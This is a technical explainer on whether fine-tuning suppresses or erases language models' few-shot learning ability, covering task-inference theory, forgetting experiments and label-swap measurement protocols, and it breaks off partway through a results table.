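# Suppression or erasure of few-shot ability in fine-tuned language models

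## Few-shot ability, fine-tuning and the two ways to lose an ability

Few-shot ability, also called in-context learning, is a language model's ability to do a task better because its prompt contains worked examples of it. For example, a model can sort film reviews into positive and negative after reading four sorted reviews, even if nobody trained it for that task. Fine-tuning, which is further training meant to make a model better at one task or easier to use, often weakens this ability. It may destroy whatever in the model supports the ability, or leave that intact and change only the model's output.

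### Learning a task from the prompt

A language model is a neural network that takes in a text and gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. After "The capital of France is", a well-trained model gives "Paris" most of the probability. To produce longer text, software picks a token based on these probabilities, appends it and runs the model again. Developers first pretrain the model on a very large and varied collection of text, adjusting its weights (the numbers, often billions of them, that determine its computation) to raise the probability of the tokens that actually come next. The result is called the base model.

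Most language models are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads, which carry information from one place in the text to another. For each token, a head computes a share for every token it can draw on. The shares add up to one, so *Attention Sensitivity Is Not Enough* (He and Hu, 2026) can treat them as a probability distribution and measure how much it changes when the examples in the prompt change. The head's query and key matrices set the shares, and its value matrix determines what information it passes on in those proportions. A model can use the examples in its prompt only through attention, because nothing else in a standard transformer connects one token with another.

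The usual terms for prompts come from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which tested GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights, on three kinds of prompt. A zero-shot prompt contains only an instruction. A one-shot prompt adds one demonstration, which is an input with its answer, and a few-shot prompt adds as many as will fit, typically 10 to 100. The weights don't change in any of these settings, and the model does the task "simply by predicting what comes next". On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% zero-shot, 68.0% one-shot and 71.2% few-shot. Few-shot ability is the gain from zero-shot to few-shot, which here is about seven points.

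Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, replaced the labels in few-shot demonstrations with random ones and found that performance barely fell across 12 models and a range of classification and multiple-choice tasks. They concluded that demonstrations help largely by showing which labels exist, what the inputs look like and how the sequence is formatted. A model can therefore score well on a few-shot prompt without learning the rule that links inputs to answers from the demonstrations.

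### What fine-tuning does

Fine-tuning continues the training of a base model on a narrower set of data. It changes the weights, which a prompt never does.

In its simplest form, supervised fine-tuning uses data from one task. Developers collect inputs with correct answers, typically thousands to hundreds of thousands of them according to Brown and colleagues, and adjust the model's weights to make each correct answer more probable. They do this by minimising the average of −log π(y\*|x), where π(y\*|x) is the probability that the model gives to the correct answer y\* after the input x. This average includes no other task, so nothing in the training protects the model's earlier abilities. Instruction tuning applies the same procedure to written requests and good replies drawn from many tasks at once.

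A further form uses human preferences. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT: people compared the model's outputs, and their choices served as a reward signal. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, set out the common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in two steps. Developers fit a reward model r(x, y) to the human choices, then train the language model to earn high reward while paying a penalty for straying from the base model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) aims at the same objective without a separate reward model. For each prompt the ideal solution is

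π\*(y|x) ∝ π_base(y|x) · exp(β · r(x, y)),

where a larger β means a weaker penalty. Suppose two replies start out equally probable and one earns 0.1 more reward. At β = 10 the better reply becomes about 2.7 times as probable as the other, and at β = 50 about 148 times. The worse reply never quite reaches zero, though a user might never see it. Real training only approximates this solution, and the formula covers only the prompts in the training data.

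### One failure, two explanations

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a base model on textual entailment, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. Every correct answer in the training data is "True" or "False". Before and after, an investigator gives the model a prompt with four labelled reviews and a fifth without a label:

| Review | Sentiment |
|---|---|
| The plot drags and the jokes fall flat. | negative |
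| I laughed from start to finish. | positive |
| A dull script and wooden acting. | negative |
| Warm, clever and beautifully shot. | positive |
| I would happily watch it again. | |

The model receives this as continuous text that ends where the fifth label should be. The base model gives "positive" a probability of 0.9 and answers correctly. The fine-tuned model gives "True" a probability of 0.97 and answers with that instead. These probabilities are invented, but real models fail in this way.

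One explanation is that fine-tuning suppressed the ability. On this account, the model still has what it needs to infer from the demonstrations that the task is sentiment classification and to tell praise from complaint, but entailment training has biased it so strongly towards true-or-false questions that four demonstrations can't overcome the bias. This explanation assumes that a model implicitly identifies the task in a prompt before performing it.

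The other explanation is that entailment training erased the ability by overwriting the weights the model used to find the pattern in the demonstrations, or those it used to judge the reviews, so it now answers "True". Restoring the ability would then take about as much training as teaching it to a comparable model that never had it.

Suppose the investigator tests the fine-tuned model on 200 such reviews and it answers "True" every time. Its accuracy is zero whether the ability was suppressed or erased, because accuracy depends only on the final answer, not on whether "positive" was a close second or ranked among thousands of irrelevant tokens. A score of 50% is also ambiguous. The model may be recovering the task on half of the prompts, or it may have kept the two label words and be guessing between them.

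The meaning of "erased" varies. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) counts a capability as erased when no prompt, password or trigger recovers it without a change to the weights, even though light fine-tuning may bring some of it back. A stricter definition looks at how much retraining it takes to recover the ability. If no prompt recovers an ability but a few steps of retraining do, it is erased under the first definition but only hidden under the stricter one.

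Fine-tuning can also first suppress an ability and later erase it in the same model, so whether an ability is hidden or erased depends on the model and how far its training has progressed. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, pretrained transformers on sequences from an artificial grammar and then fine-tuned them on sequences that used only some of its rules. The models soon stopped producing sequences with the omitted rules, but their ability to interpret those rules in a prompt decayed only after orders of magnitude more training.

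### Reports of the loss

In *Two-Stage LLM Fine-Tuning with Less Specialization and More Generalization*, Wang, Si and colleagues (2022) gave an early report of a drastic loss of few-shot ability. They fine-tuned one copy of mT5 XXL, a multilingual model with 13 billion parameters, on an entailment dataset and another on English-to-French translation, then gave both copies few-shot prompts for eight other tasks. The scores below are for prompts with four demonstrations. Classification scores are accuracies, question-answering scores are exact-match rates, and translation and summarization scores measure overlap with a reference text.

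| Task | Base model | After entailment | After translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CB (inference) | 51.8 | 82.1 | 32.1 |
| WiC (word meaning) | 49.7 | 50.2 | 49.1 |
| TriviaQA (questions) | 19.0 | 0.1 | 3.1 |
| WebQuestions (questions) | 13.0 | 0.0 | 6.2 |
| English to German | 8.8 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| English to Romanian | 3.9 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| XSum (summaries) | 2.4 | 0.0 | 1.9 |
| WikiLingua (summaries) | 1.3 | 0.0 | 0.4 |

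After entailment training, scores fell to about zero on every task that calls for something other than a short classification label. The score on CB, whose answers share the entailment format, rose by thirty points. The question-answering results are the clearest evidence of a real loss, because the base model was already at chance on WiC, a two-way choice, and poor at translation and summarization.

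After 300 steps of fine-tuning, the model answered 90% of TriviaQA prompts with "True" or "False", and after 500 steps it answered more than 99% of requests for a German translation the same way. Given a news story about a Formula 1 race and a prompt with one sample summary, the base model wrote that Hamilton had won the British Grand Prix (it was the Italian one), and the fine-tuned model wrote "True". Wang and colleagues trace much of the loss to overfitting to the form of the training answers, which they call format specialization. This fits well with the view that the ability is suppressed rather than erased, but counting "True" and "False" answers cannot establish it, since a model that had lost its question-answering ability could give the same answers.

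Instruction tuning reduces few-shot ability less uniformly. In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) compared the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. In some tasks, such as predicting one person's survey answers from their earlier ones, the demonstrations have to override what the model would otherwise answer. On these tasks, instruction tuning significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in 7. On general capability tests, it lowered accuracy in 2 of 24 comparisons and raised it in 8. Instruction tuning seems to do little harm where the demonstrations only prompt an ability the model already has. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that the tuned models may have very strong priors, but they leave testing this hypothesis to later work.

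Lee, Sohn and Lee (2026) study the same problem theoretically in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting In-Context Learning*. They analyse a single simplified attention layer whose tasks are linear rules, y = θᵀx plus noise, with a different θ for each task. The pretrained layer weighs each demonstration by how its input relates to the new one, and with enough demonstrations its error falls to the noise variance σ², the lowest possible error. They then fine-tune all the parameters to solve one task, θ₀, without demonstrations. In the solution they derive, the value matrix stores θ₀, and the entries that compared inputs are zero. The layer now weighs all demonstrations equally, and its prediction averages out towards zero as they accumulate. The error rises to σ² + θᵀΣθ, where Σ is the covariance of the inputs. This is the same error as always predicting 0, and it occurs even when the task is θ₀.

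Fine-tuning removes the few-shot ability from the weights of this one-layer model, which proves that ordinary fine-tuning can in principle erase an ability. However, the model is trained all the way to its optimum, and developers of large models stop far short of that. Lee and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to answer humanities questions from the MMLU benchmark without demonstrations. As the theory predicts, its accuracy rose without demonstrations and fell with seven of them, but these accuracies are not enough to determine whether the mechanism was the same as in the one-layer model.

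### Why the difference matters

A developer may be able to restore a hidden ability with a better prompt or a short retraining, but an erased one requires returning to the base model or running a full course of training. Dierking and colleagues give an example of a simple repair. They fine-tuned models towards one side of disagreements over cultural values, and the models gradually lost the ability to answer from the opposite side when told to. In most failures the models could no longer recognise which answer matched the requested view, which they call a "can't" failure as opposed to a "won't". Fine-tuning on recognition questions alone restored much of the lost ability. However, they prompted the models with instructions rather than demonstrations, and this kind of recovery is evidence of a hidden ability only if a model that never had the ability would learn it more slowly.

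When a fine-tuned model fails a test of a hazardous skill, evaluators need to know whether a user could still elicit the skill with a different prompt. Luo and colleagues argue that suppressing an unwanted behaviour through safety training does not ensure that the representations behind it are gone.

If fine-tuning mostly suppresses the abilities a model seems to lose, its main effect is to change which existing abilities the model applies to a prompt. If it mostly erases them, developers would have to protect old skills while training new ones.

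An investigator can order the tests by the effort and access they require. The investigator first writes down the rival explanations and their predictions, because a prediction made after the result proves little. The next step is to check that the model has really stopped learning from examples, by comparing its results on correctly labelled demonstrations with its results on demonstrations whose labels are swapped. Changing the wording or language of the prompt while keeping the task, and then adding more demonstrations, requires only the ability to send the model text. Comparing the next-token probabilities of the base and fine-tuned models requires access to those probabilities, and examining the attention heads that support few-shot learning requires the weights. Brief retraining comes last because it alters the model, and the investigator has to give the same retraining to a comparable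 model that never had the ability. The length of the original fine-tuning and the size of the model affect all of these results, so the investigator has to allow for both.

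## Write down the rival explanations and what each predicts

A few-shot prompt gives examples of a task without stating what the task is. To label the fifth film review, a model has to work out from the first four that the task is sentiment classification, then judge whether the reviewer liked the film. Fine-tuning can interfere with either step, and a formula from the theory of in-context learning separates them.

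### The answer as a sum over tasks

P(answer | demonstrations, input) = Σ P(answer | task, input) × P(task | demonstrations, input)

The sum runs over every task the model can carry out. P(answer | task, input) is the probability the model would give the answer if it were certain of the task. The task function is the part of the model's computation that produces this probability. P(task | demonstrations, input) is the probability the model gives to the prompt posing that task. Suppose the base model gives sentiment classification a probability of 0.9999 after four labelled reviews, and its sentiment function gives "positive" 0.9 for the fifth. The product is about 0.9, and the other tasks add almost nothing.

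Implicit task inference is the idea that a model first works out which task a prompt poses and then carries it out. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie et al., 2021) treats each pretraining document as generated from a hidden concept that governs which tokens follow which. Biographies, for example, tend to run from a name to a nationality to an occupation. A model that predicts such text well has to infer the concept from the text so far, although it is never trained to name one. The same inference works on a prompt such as "Albert Einstein was German, Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, Marie Curie was", where GPT-3 gives "Polish" the highest probability as the next word.

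Xie and colleagues write an integral over concepts. *Understanding Emergent In-Context Learning from a Kernel Regression Perspective* (2023) assumes a large finite number of tasks, which allows a sum in place of the integral. *In-context learning and Occam's razor* (2024) labels the two factors "condition on the latent" and "infer latent".

Bayes' rule splits the probability of a task further:

P(task | demonstrations, input) ∝ P(task) × P(demonstrations, input | task)

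P(task) is the task prior, the probability the model assigns to the task before reading any demonstrations. The other term is the probability of the prompt given the task. For example, four reviews that each end in a sentiment word are much more probable if the task is sentiment classification than if it is entailment. If the demonstrations count as independent evidence, each one multiplies the odds in favour of the right task, so a few of them can overcome a strong prior against it.

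Xie and colleagues prove a version of this. As the number of demonstrations n grows, the weight of each wrong concept relative to the right one shrinks like exp(n·r), where r is negative. The proof assumes that the right concept has a prior above zero, and that each demonstration provides more information about the concept than is lost at the unnatural transitions in the prompt, such as a jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi" that a biography would hardly ever make. If the transitions remove more information than the demonstrations provide, adding demonstrations need not help. In small models trained on synthetic text of this kind, accuracy rose with the number and length of the demonstrations.

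Real models show something similar. Confavreux, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing the Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning and Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, gave Llama 3 8B pairs of integers labelled "Baz" or "Rud", with a straight line dividing the two classes. The model learned the boundary from the prompt, and did better when the boundary matched a familiar rule, such as which of the two numbers is larger. When the labels in the prompt strictly alternated, the model ignored the numbers and gave every new pair the label that came next in the alternation. In the formula's terms, it had settled on a different task. However, Confavreux and colleagues cite follow-up work as a reason not to assume that Bayesian accounts carry over to larger models trained on natural text. The formula is safest as a way to keep track of where a loss can occur, without assuming that a transformer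 computes anything like it.

### Three explanations

The formula has three parts that fine-tuning could change, and each gives a different explanation of a failed few-shot test.

**The task prior has shifted.** On the suppression account, fine-tuning has raised P(task) for the fine-tuned task and left the other two parts of the formula intact. *Unlocking the Power of Function Vectors for Characterizing and Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) credits Kotha and colleagues with a "task inference hypothesis" of this general kind, which traces forgetting to conflicts between a model's task processors.

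**The task function has been overwritten.** The model still identifies the prompt as sentiment classification, but the computation that distinguished praise from complaint is gone or now produces something else. Only this task has been erased, so the model can still learn other tasks from demonstrations.

**Fine-tuning has damaged the model's ability to infer a task from demonstrations.** The model can still classify sentiment, but labelled reviews no longer lead it to do so. This is a loss of few-shot ability itself, even if every task function is intact. This explanation predicts that an instruction naming the task would still get a correct answer, but no set of demonstrations would. It also predicts damage on tasks unrelated to the fine-tuning, with the worst damage on tasks that only demonstrations can convey, such as sorting number pairs into "Baz" and "Rud".

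This example uses invented numbers to compare the three explanations. It has only two tasks, sentiment and entailment, and the base model starts with even odds between them. Each demonstration multiplies the odds for sentiment by 10. For the new review, the sentiment function gives "positive" a probability of 0.9, and the entailment function gives "True" a probability of 0.98.

| Model | Change from the base model | "positive", 4 demonstrations | "True", 4 demonstrations | "positive", 8 demonstrations |
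|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | none | 0.90 | below 0.001 | 0.90 |
| Shifted prior | prior odds of 1,000,000 to 1 for entailment | 0.009 | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| Overwritten function | sentiment function gives "True" 0.97, "positive" 0.009 | 0.009 | 0.97 | 0.009 |
| Damaged reading | demonstrations leave the odds unchanged; prior odds of 100 to 1 for entailment | 0.009 | 0.97 | 0.009 |

With four demonstrations, the three fine-tuned models give the same answer with the same probability. Adding four more demonstrations identifies the model with the shifted prior. An instruction to classify the review by sentiment would then distinguish the other two models, because it would work on the model whose reading of the demonstrations is damaged and fail on the model whose function was overwritten.

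The example also shows that the explanations can combine. If the demonstrations have no influence, the prior alone determines the task, so even a modest shift towards entailment is enough to produce "True" every time. Damage to the model's reading of demonstrations need not be permanent. The attention heads that compare demonstrations may still work while other parts of the model outweigh their contribution, in which case few-shot ability is suppressed rather than erased.

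### How training could hide a task

A model can easily fit the entailment data by shifting its prior, because becoming more certain that every prompt is an entailment question lowers its training loss on every example at once.

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic*, worked out in detail how such a shared change can hide old material without removing it. They studied facts rather than tasks. Their starting point is an associative memory, a small network that stores pairs of keys and values. The key stands for a question, such as where a particular person works, and the value is the answer. Each key has the form

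k_i = √α · μ + √(1 − α) · e_i,

where μ is a component that all keys share, e_i is specific to fact i, and α sets how much the keys have in common. A first layer turns the key into a hidden state, a normalization step rescales that state to a fixed length, and a second layer turns it into a score for every possible answer.

Palit and colleagues split the possible answers in half. The network first learned a set of facts A, with answers in one half, and a set B, with answers in the other. They then trained it only on new facts whose answers lay in B's half. During this training, recall of A went through three phases.

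In the collapse, recall of A drops before the network has learned the new facts. An update for one new fact moves the hidden states of all keys, because the keys resemble one another through μ. To a good approximation, each old hidden state moves by −α times the average error on the new facts. Early in training those errors have a common part, because the network spreads its predictions over both halves of the answers while every correct new answer lies in one half. The common part enters every hidden state with weight α, whereas the error on a single new fact enters its own state with weight 1/n, where n is the number of new facts. With α = 0.5 and 128 new facts, as in the simulations, the common part has 64 times the weight. All the old states shift together towards the half containing the new answers, and the answers to A score lower than the new ones. The states keep nearly the same positions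 relative to one another, so the information that distinguishes the facts of A survives.

In the **recovery**, recall of A partly returns, although the network isn't trained on A again. Normalization fixes the length of the hidden state, so a growing shift shrinks the part that identifies the fact. This helps at first, because for the new facts that part still points to wrong answers. Once the network has learned the new facts, the shift interferes with answering them correctly, and further training removes it.

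Under the **erosion** explanation, recall of A declines slowly and permanently. Each update also moves every old state slightly in its own direction, and these changes accumulate because nothing reverses them.

Removing any ingredient changes the pattern. If the keys share little structure, or if the new answers come from both halves, only gradual forgetting remains. Without normalization, the collapse is permanent.

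Palit and colleagues found the same three phases in an eight-layer transformer they trained on invented biographies. At the bottom of the collapse, it recalled only 12% of the old facts, but for 86% of them it still ranked the correct answer first among the answers in its own half. Subtracting the average change in the scores of old facts removed the collapse and left the slow erosion. This is good evidence that the collapse was a loss of access.

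Palit and colleagues then tested a pretrained language model, OLMo 2 1B, on 422 facts. It answered 87% of them correctly before fine-tuning. One fine-tuning run taught the model about invented people with random employers and cities. Another taught it the manufacturers of real products it didn't know. No new answer in either run began with the same token as an old one. The researchers also edited copies of the model by removing the strongest single direction from each weight update. That direction held about 15% of the update's squared size. Removing a random direction of the same size made no difference to recall.

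| New facts | Training steps | Old facts recalled | Old facts recalled after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 80 | 28% | 77% |
| Invented people | 400 | 38% | 70% |
| Real products | 80 | 73% | 88% |
| Real products | 400 | 55% | 79% |

When the model was trained on facts about invented people, its few-shot ability collapsed, partly recovered and then eroded. With real products it never recovered, though the edit restored most of what was lost. Palit and colleagues attribute the difference to what the new facts have in common. An invented person's name gives no clue to their employer, so the shared shift stops helping once the model has learned to favour the right group of answers. The kind of product is a clue to its maker, so the shift keeps helping and training never removes it.

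The edit also lowered accuracy on new facts, from 90% to 40% at step 400 in the run with invented people. In the run with real products, though, the edited model recalled more old facts than the unedited model had when it was equally accurate on new facts, so the edit did more than reverse the training.

Entailment training resembles these set-ups because its answers come from a tiny part of the vocabulary, its prompts share a template, and every standard transformer has normalization layers. If the explanation of the product run is right, training on a task with a learnable rule would tend to hide older abilities without later bringing them back, because the shared shift would keep helping. This prediction is an extrapolation. Palit and colleagues tested recall of facts in a single pretrained model, with no demonstrations in the prompts, so their experiments have no counterpart to P(task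 | demonstrations, input). The experiments show that fine-tuning can bias a model's answers while leaving the stored material in place, but whether a shifted task prior arises the same way remains open.

### How training could overwrite a task function

Fine-tuning rewards a model for keeping the information its training task needs, and the model may discard the rest. Confavreux and colleagues compared Llama 3 8B's activations when it learned the number-pair task from 200 demonstrations per class in the prompt and when it was fine-tuned on the same examples. The two versions were about equally accurate. In the fine-tuned version, the activations for all inputs had collapsed by the middle layers into two clusters, one for each label, pointing in opposite directions. In the prompted version, the activations stayed varied through all the layers. The collapse deepened with further training even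 after accuracy had stopped rising. It was milder with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains only a small add-on to the weights.

A sentiment function can't work if earlier layers have discarded the tone of the review. But Confavreux and colleagues measured the collapse on inputs from the training task. They did not test whether the model had lost features it needed for other tasks, or whether those features reappeared when the prompt posed another task.

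Jiang and colleagues found evidence against overwriting as the main cause. They fine-tuned four chat models on sequences of tasks, with LoRA in the main experiments, and tested them on four other tasks, including commonsense questions and counting objects. If fine-tuning had overwritten a task function, the model should fail at that task with or without demonstrations. In all 12 combinations of model and training sequence, however, the average score with five demonstrations fell further than the score with none. After a series of classification tasks, Llama 2 7B Chat dropped from 42.2 to 37.7 without demonstrations and from 46.6 to 27.0 with five, so demonstrations that had helped before the fine-tuning now lowered the score. Two of the sequences raised the zero-shot average of Llama 2 13B Chat while lowering its five-shot average.

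Jiang and colleagues conclude from experiments with function vectors (sums of attention-head outputs that represent a task) that fine-tuning mainly changes which task function an input activates. The scores alone are equally consistent with a shifted prior and with a damaged ability to read the demonstrations.

### How training could damage the reading of demonstrations

In the one-layer linear-attention model of Lee and colleagues, fine-tuning all parameters on a single task θ₀ removes the layer's means of comparing inputs. From the solution that they derive, its prediction after n demonstrations works out as

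[θ₀ᵀx + Σ(θ₀ᵀxᵢ + yᵢ/w)] / (n + 1),

where x is the new input, xᵢ and yᵢ are the demonstrated inputs and answers, and w is any positive constant. With no demonstrations this is θ₀ᵀx, the best possible answer. With seven demonstrations the correct answer makes up only one eighth of the prediction, and the rest is an average over unrelated inputs. The layer has stored the right rule and the demonstrations dilute it.

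Lee and colleagues then keep the query and key matrices frozen and fine-tune only the value matrix. The layer now stores a copy of θ₀ scaled by 1/(d + 4), where d is the number of input dimensions, and it still compares inputs. The table gives the errors that their formulas imply for d = 5, a noise variance of 0.1 and a target task whose signal has variance 1. The lowest possible error is 0.1.

| Layer | Target task, no demonstrations | Target task, unlimited demonstrations | Opposite task, unlimited demonstrations |
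|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 1.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| All parameters fine-tuned | 0.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Value matrix fine-tuned | 0.32 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

Training only the value matrix loses some zero-shot accuracy but keeps nearly all the few-shot ability, including on the opposite task, −θ₀. The figures in the last row assume that the weight on the demonstrated answers stays at its pretrained value of 1. Changing that weight would not affect the zero-shot loss, because without demonstrations there are no answers for it to multiply. Layers that Lee and colleagues trained on simulated data matched the theory closely. Adding a few-shot loss on the target task improved few-shot accuracy on that task but reduced it on others, and the reduction was larger for tasks less like the target.

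This layer reads the demonstrations and performs the task in a single computation. It can therefore be used to show how fine-tuning might destroy the reading, but not the case where the stored task functions survive that loss.

Lee and colleagues made the same comparison in their MMLU experiment with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had already been instruction-tuned. They trained it with LoRA on 1,000 humanities questions, using answers that included reasoning traces from another model. The table shows accuracy in percent.

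| Model | Humanities, 0 demonstrations | Humanities, 7 demonstrations | STEM, 0 demonstrations | STEM, 7 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 63.6 | 70.1 | 70.7 | 71.8 |
| Query, key and value matrices trained | 69.3 | 66.1 | 68.3 | 66.7 |
| Value matrix trained | 70.2 | 67.8 | 65.2 | 71.4 |

With seven demonstrations, fine-tuning only the value matrix reduced performance less than the other fine-tuning method did, in humanities and especially in science and technology. Lee and colleagues recommend it to developers who want to preserve general few-shot ability. But neither method preserved the benefit of demonstrations in humanities. The demonstrations added 6.5 points before fine-tuning, and afterwards they subtracted 3.2 points in one model and 2.5 in the other.

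The differences are also small. The test set had 1,000 questions in four categories, so if the categories are equal in size, the 1.7-point gap between the two fine-tuned models in humanities is about four questions. A prompt with seven demonstrations may also look less like the training data than a prompt with none, which would lower accuracy without any damage to attention. Lee and colleagues call the experiment illustrative rather than conclusive.

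In the transformer trained on biographies, Palit and colleagues traced 84% of the shift that hid the old facts to the value and output weights of attention, and only 11% to the query and key weights. In the linear-attention layer, the loss of few-shot ability came from the query and key matrices. Hiding old material and damaging the model's ability to read demonstrations may therefore involve changes to different weights, although nobody has confirmed this in one large model.

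### What each explanation predicts

Changing the prompt helps if fine-tuning shifted the model's prior, because a prompt that looks unlike the fine-tuning data gives the model less reason to assume the fine-tuned task. It shouldn't help if fine-tuning overwrote the function. If fine-tuning damaged the model's reading of the demonstrations, rewording them changes little, but an instruction that names the task restores the answer. Such an instruction also overcomes a shifted prior, so if it works, we can rule out an overwritten function but can't tell which of the other two explanations is right.

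**More demonstrations** should eventually overcome a shifted prior. In the invented example, a model with a prior a million times stronger needs six extra demonstrations to catch up with the base model. If the function was overwritten, stronger evidence about which task it is does not help, though a model that reads demonstrations well might learn the task afresh from a long prompt. If the model's ability to read demonstrations is damaged, extra ones have no effect or make performance worse, as in the linear-attention layer.

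Token probabilities contain information that the final answer does not. If fine-tuning shifted the prior, "positive" may have a tiny probability and still be more likely than "negative" on favourable reviews, much as the old facts kept their rank within their own half of the answers. If fine-tuning overwrote the function, the model should rank the two labels no better than chance. If it damaged the model's reading of the demonstrations, the probabilities barely change when the demonstrations do.

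Internal interventions act directly on the model's activations or weights. Adding a representation of the task to the activations should work whether fine-tuning shifted the model's prior or damaged its reading of the demonstrations, because the representation supplies the task without them. Putting the base model's query and key weights back into the fine-tuned model can separate the two explanations. If that restores learning from demonstrations, fine-tuning had damaged the model's ability to read them.

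**Brief retraining** should quickly undo a shifted prior, and practice on one hidden task should help the others, because the same shift affects them all. In the associative memory, Palit and colleagues mixed 16 of the 128 old facts into the training on new ones, and at the low point recall of the old facts they left out was 50%, compared with 17% without the mixing. Retraining should also quickly remove a wrapper, which is a small change learned on top of an intact capability. An overwritten function should return about as slowly as a never-trained control learns it, and relearning it should not help with other tasks. If the model's ability to read demonstrations is damaged, retraining on a task without demonstrations should improve that task but not the model's ability to learn others from a prompt.

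These predictions assume that only one explanation holds. If fine-tuning has both shifted a model's prior and weakened a task function, the model should show partial recovery on several of the tests.

| Test | The task prior has shifted | The task function has been overwritten | The reading of demonstrations has been damaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed prompt, same task | Accuracy returns when the prompt looks unlike the fine-tuning data | Accuracy stays low in every wording | New wordings of the demonstrations fail; an instruction naming the task works |
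| More demonstrations | Accuracy rises late, then approaches the base model's | Little gain, unless the model learns the task afresh | No gain, or a loss |
| Token probabilities | The correct label is improbable but ranks above the task's other labels | The task's labels may be probable, but their order is at chance | Probabilities barely respond to the demonstrations |
| Internal interventions | Adding a task representation, or removing the shared shift, restores the answers | Adding a task representation fails; only the base model's weights for that function help | Adding a task representation works; so does restoring the weights that compare demonstrations |
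| Brief retraining | Fast return, which spreads to other hidden tasks | About as slow as the never-trained control, one task at a time | Retraining without demonstrations restores single tasks, not the ability to learn from a prompt |

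## Measure whether the model still learns from examples

All three explanations assume that the model has lost few-shot ability, but a low score on a few-shot prompt does not establish this. A model that has lost it could still score well, since Min and colleagues found that models did almost as well with randomly labelled demonstrations as with correct ones. The investigator needs a measure that depends on whether the model uses the pairing of inputs with labels.

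### Three prompts, two models

The investigator chooses tasks that were not in the fine-tuning data. For each test input, the investigator draws a few labelled examples and writes three prompts, all of which contain the test input. The matched prompt also contains the examples with their correct labels. The swapped prompt contains the same examples in the same order, but with the two labels exchanged. The third prompt contains no examples. The investigator gives the same prompts to the base and fine-tuned models and scores every answer against the test input's correct label before the swap.

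The matched-minus-swapped gap is the accuracy on matched prompts minus the accuracy on swapped ones. A model that ignores the labels gives the same answer to both prompts, so its gap is zero however accurate it is. A model that follows the labels perfectly scores 1 on matched prompts and 0 on swapped ones, so its gap is 1. With two possible answers, the share of answers that agree with the demonstrations is 0.5 + gap/2. A gap of 0.3 means the model follows the demonstrations 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

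Researchers score prompts with swapped labels in two opposite ways. Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, kept the original labels as the correct answers, so a model that learned from the demonstrations scored below 50%. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) used the swapped labels as the correct answers, so a high score meant the model had learned from them. Anyone comparing published results has to check which convention each paper used.

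The same 2025 work gives a reason to include wrong labels. Two of its small models, Zamba2-1.2B and Mamba2-1.3B, improved only marginally with correct demonstrations, but their scores fell sharply when every demonstration was wrong. A test with only correct demonstrations would have suggested that the models hardly used them.

### Why the labels should be arbitrary

A model can classify a film review as "positive" or "negative" from what it already knows about those words. Fine-tuning can change how strongly the model relies on that knowledge, which changes the gap even if the model learns from a prompt as well as before.

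Wei and colleagues compared PaLM, a family of Google models, with its instruction-tuned version, Flan-PaLM. They concluded that instruction tuning had improved the models' ability to learn which label goes with which input, and had strengthened their reliance on the meaning of the labels even more. When they replaced the labels with "foo" and "bar", Flan-PaLM did better than PaLM, and the smallest model gained the most. When they gave the models 16 demonstrations per class with all the labels flipped, PaLM's accuracy fell as low as 31%, so it was following the flipped labels, while Flan-PaLM's never fell below the level of guessing. The flipped-label test alone would have suggested that instruction tuning had damaged learning from demonstrations.

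Arbitrary labels remove that meaning. If the investigator also assigns them at random for each test item, so that "A" stands for animals in one prompt and vehicles in another, the model can determine the right label only from the demonstrations. The swapped prompt then poses a task as reasonable as the matched one, with the answers reversed. Accuracy without demonstrations should be close to 50%, and a clear departure would mean that the labels or the inputs reveal the answer.

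A model that succeeds with arbitrary labels may still be relying on old knowledge. *Can In-context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-distribution Tasks?* (2024) suggests that a model shown the labels "foo" and "bar" first works out the familiar label, such as "positive", and then looks up which new word goes with it in the prompt. A gap above zero therefore shows that the model can read a label assignment from the demonstrations, but not that it can learn an unfamiliar rule. A better test of that is to have it classify number pairs by which side of an arbitrary line they fall on.

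Arbitrary labels also make the task harder. *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (2023) tested GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT models and found that small models, and models given few demonstrations, mostly did worse with abstract labels than with natural labels assigned at random. The largest models, given 32 demonstrations, did far better with abstract labels. An undamaged small base model may therefore show no gap after four demonstrations.

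### A test on Llama-2-7B

He and Hu applied this protocol to Llama-2-7B, a Meta model with seven billion parameters. They built 480 test items, called episodes, each of which splits inputs into two classes by meaning and gives the classes arbitrary labels. They compared only the probabilities of the two label tokens, so the model could not fail by answering in the wrong form. The base model scored 0.669 on matched prompts, 0.363 on swapped prompts and 0.492 without demonstrations. The gap of 0.306 between matched and swapped prompts means that the model followed the demonstrations about 65% of the time.

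They then trained four copies for 5,000 steps on the same mixture of instruction data. They froze attention in one copy and the multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which process each token separately, in another. They trained all the weights of the other two, one of which also had an extra training objective that concerned its attention. All four copies scored 0.492 without demonstrations.

| Model | Matched | Swapped | Gap | 95% interval |
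|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.669 | 0.363 | 0.306 | 0.231 to 0.379 |
| Attention frozen | 0.663 | 0.360 | 0.302 | 0.235 to 0.371 |
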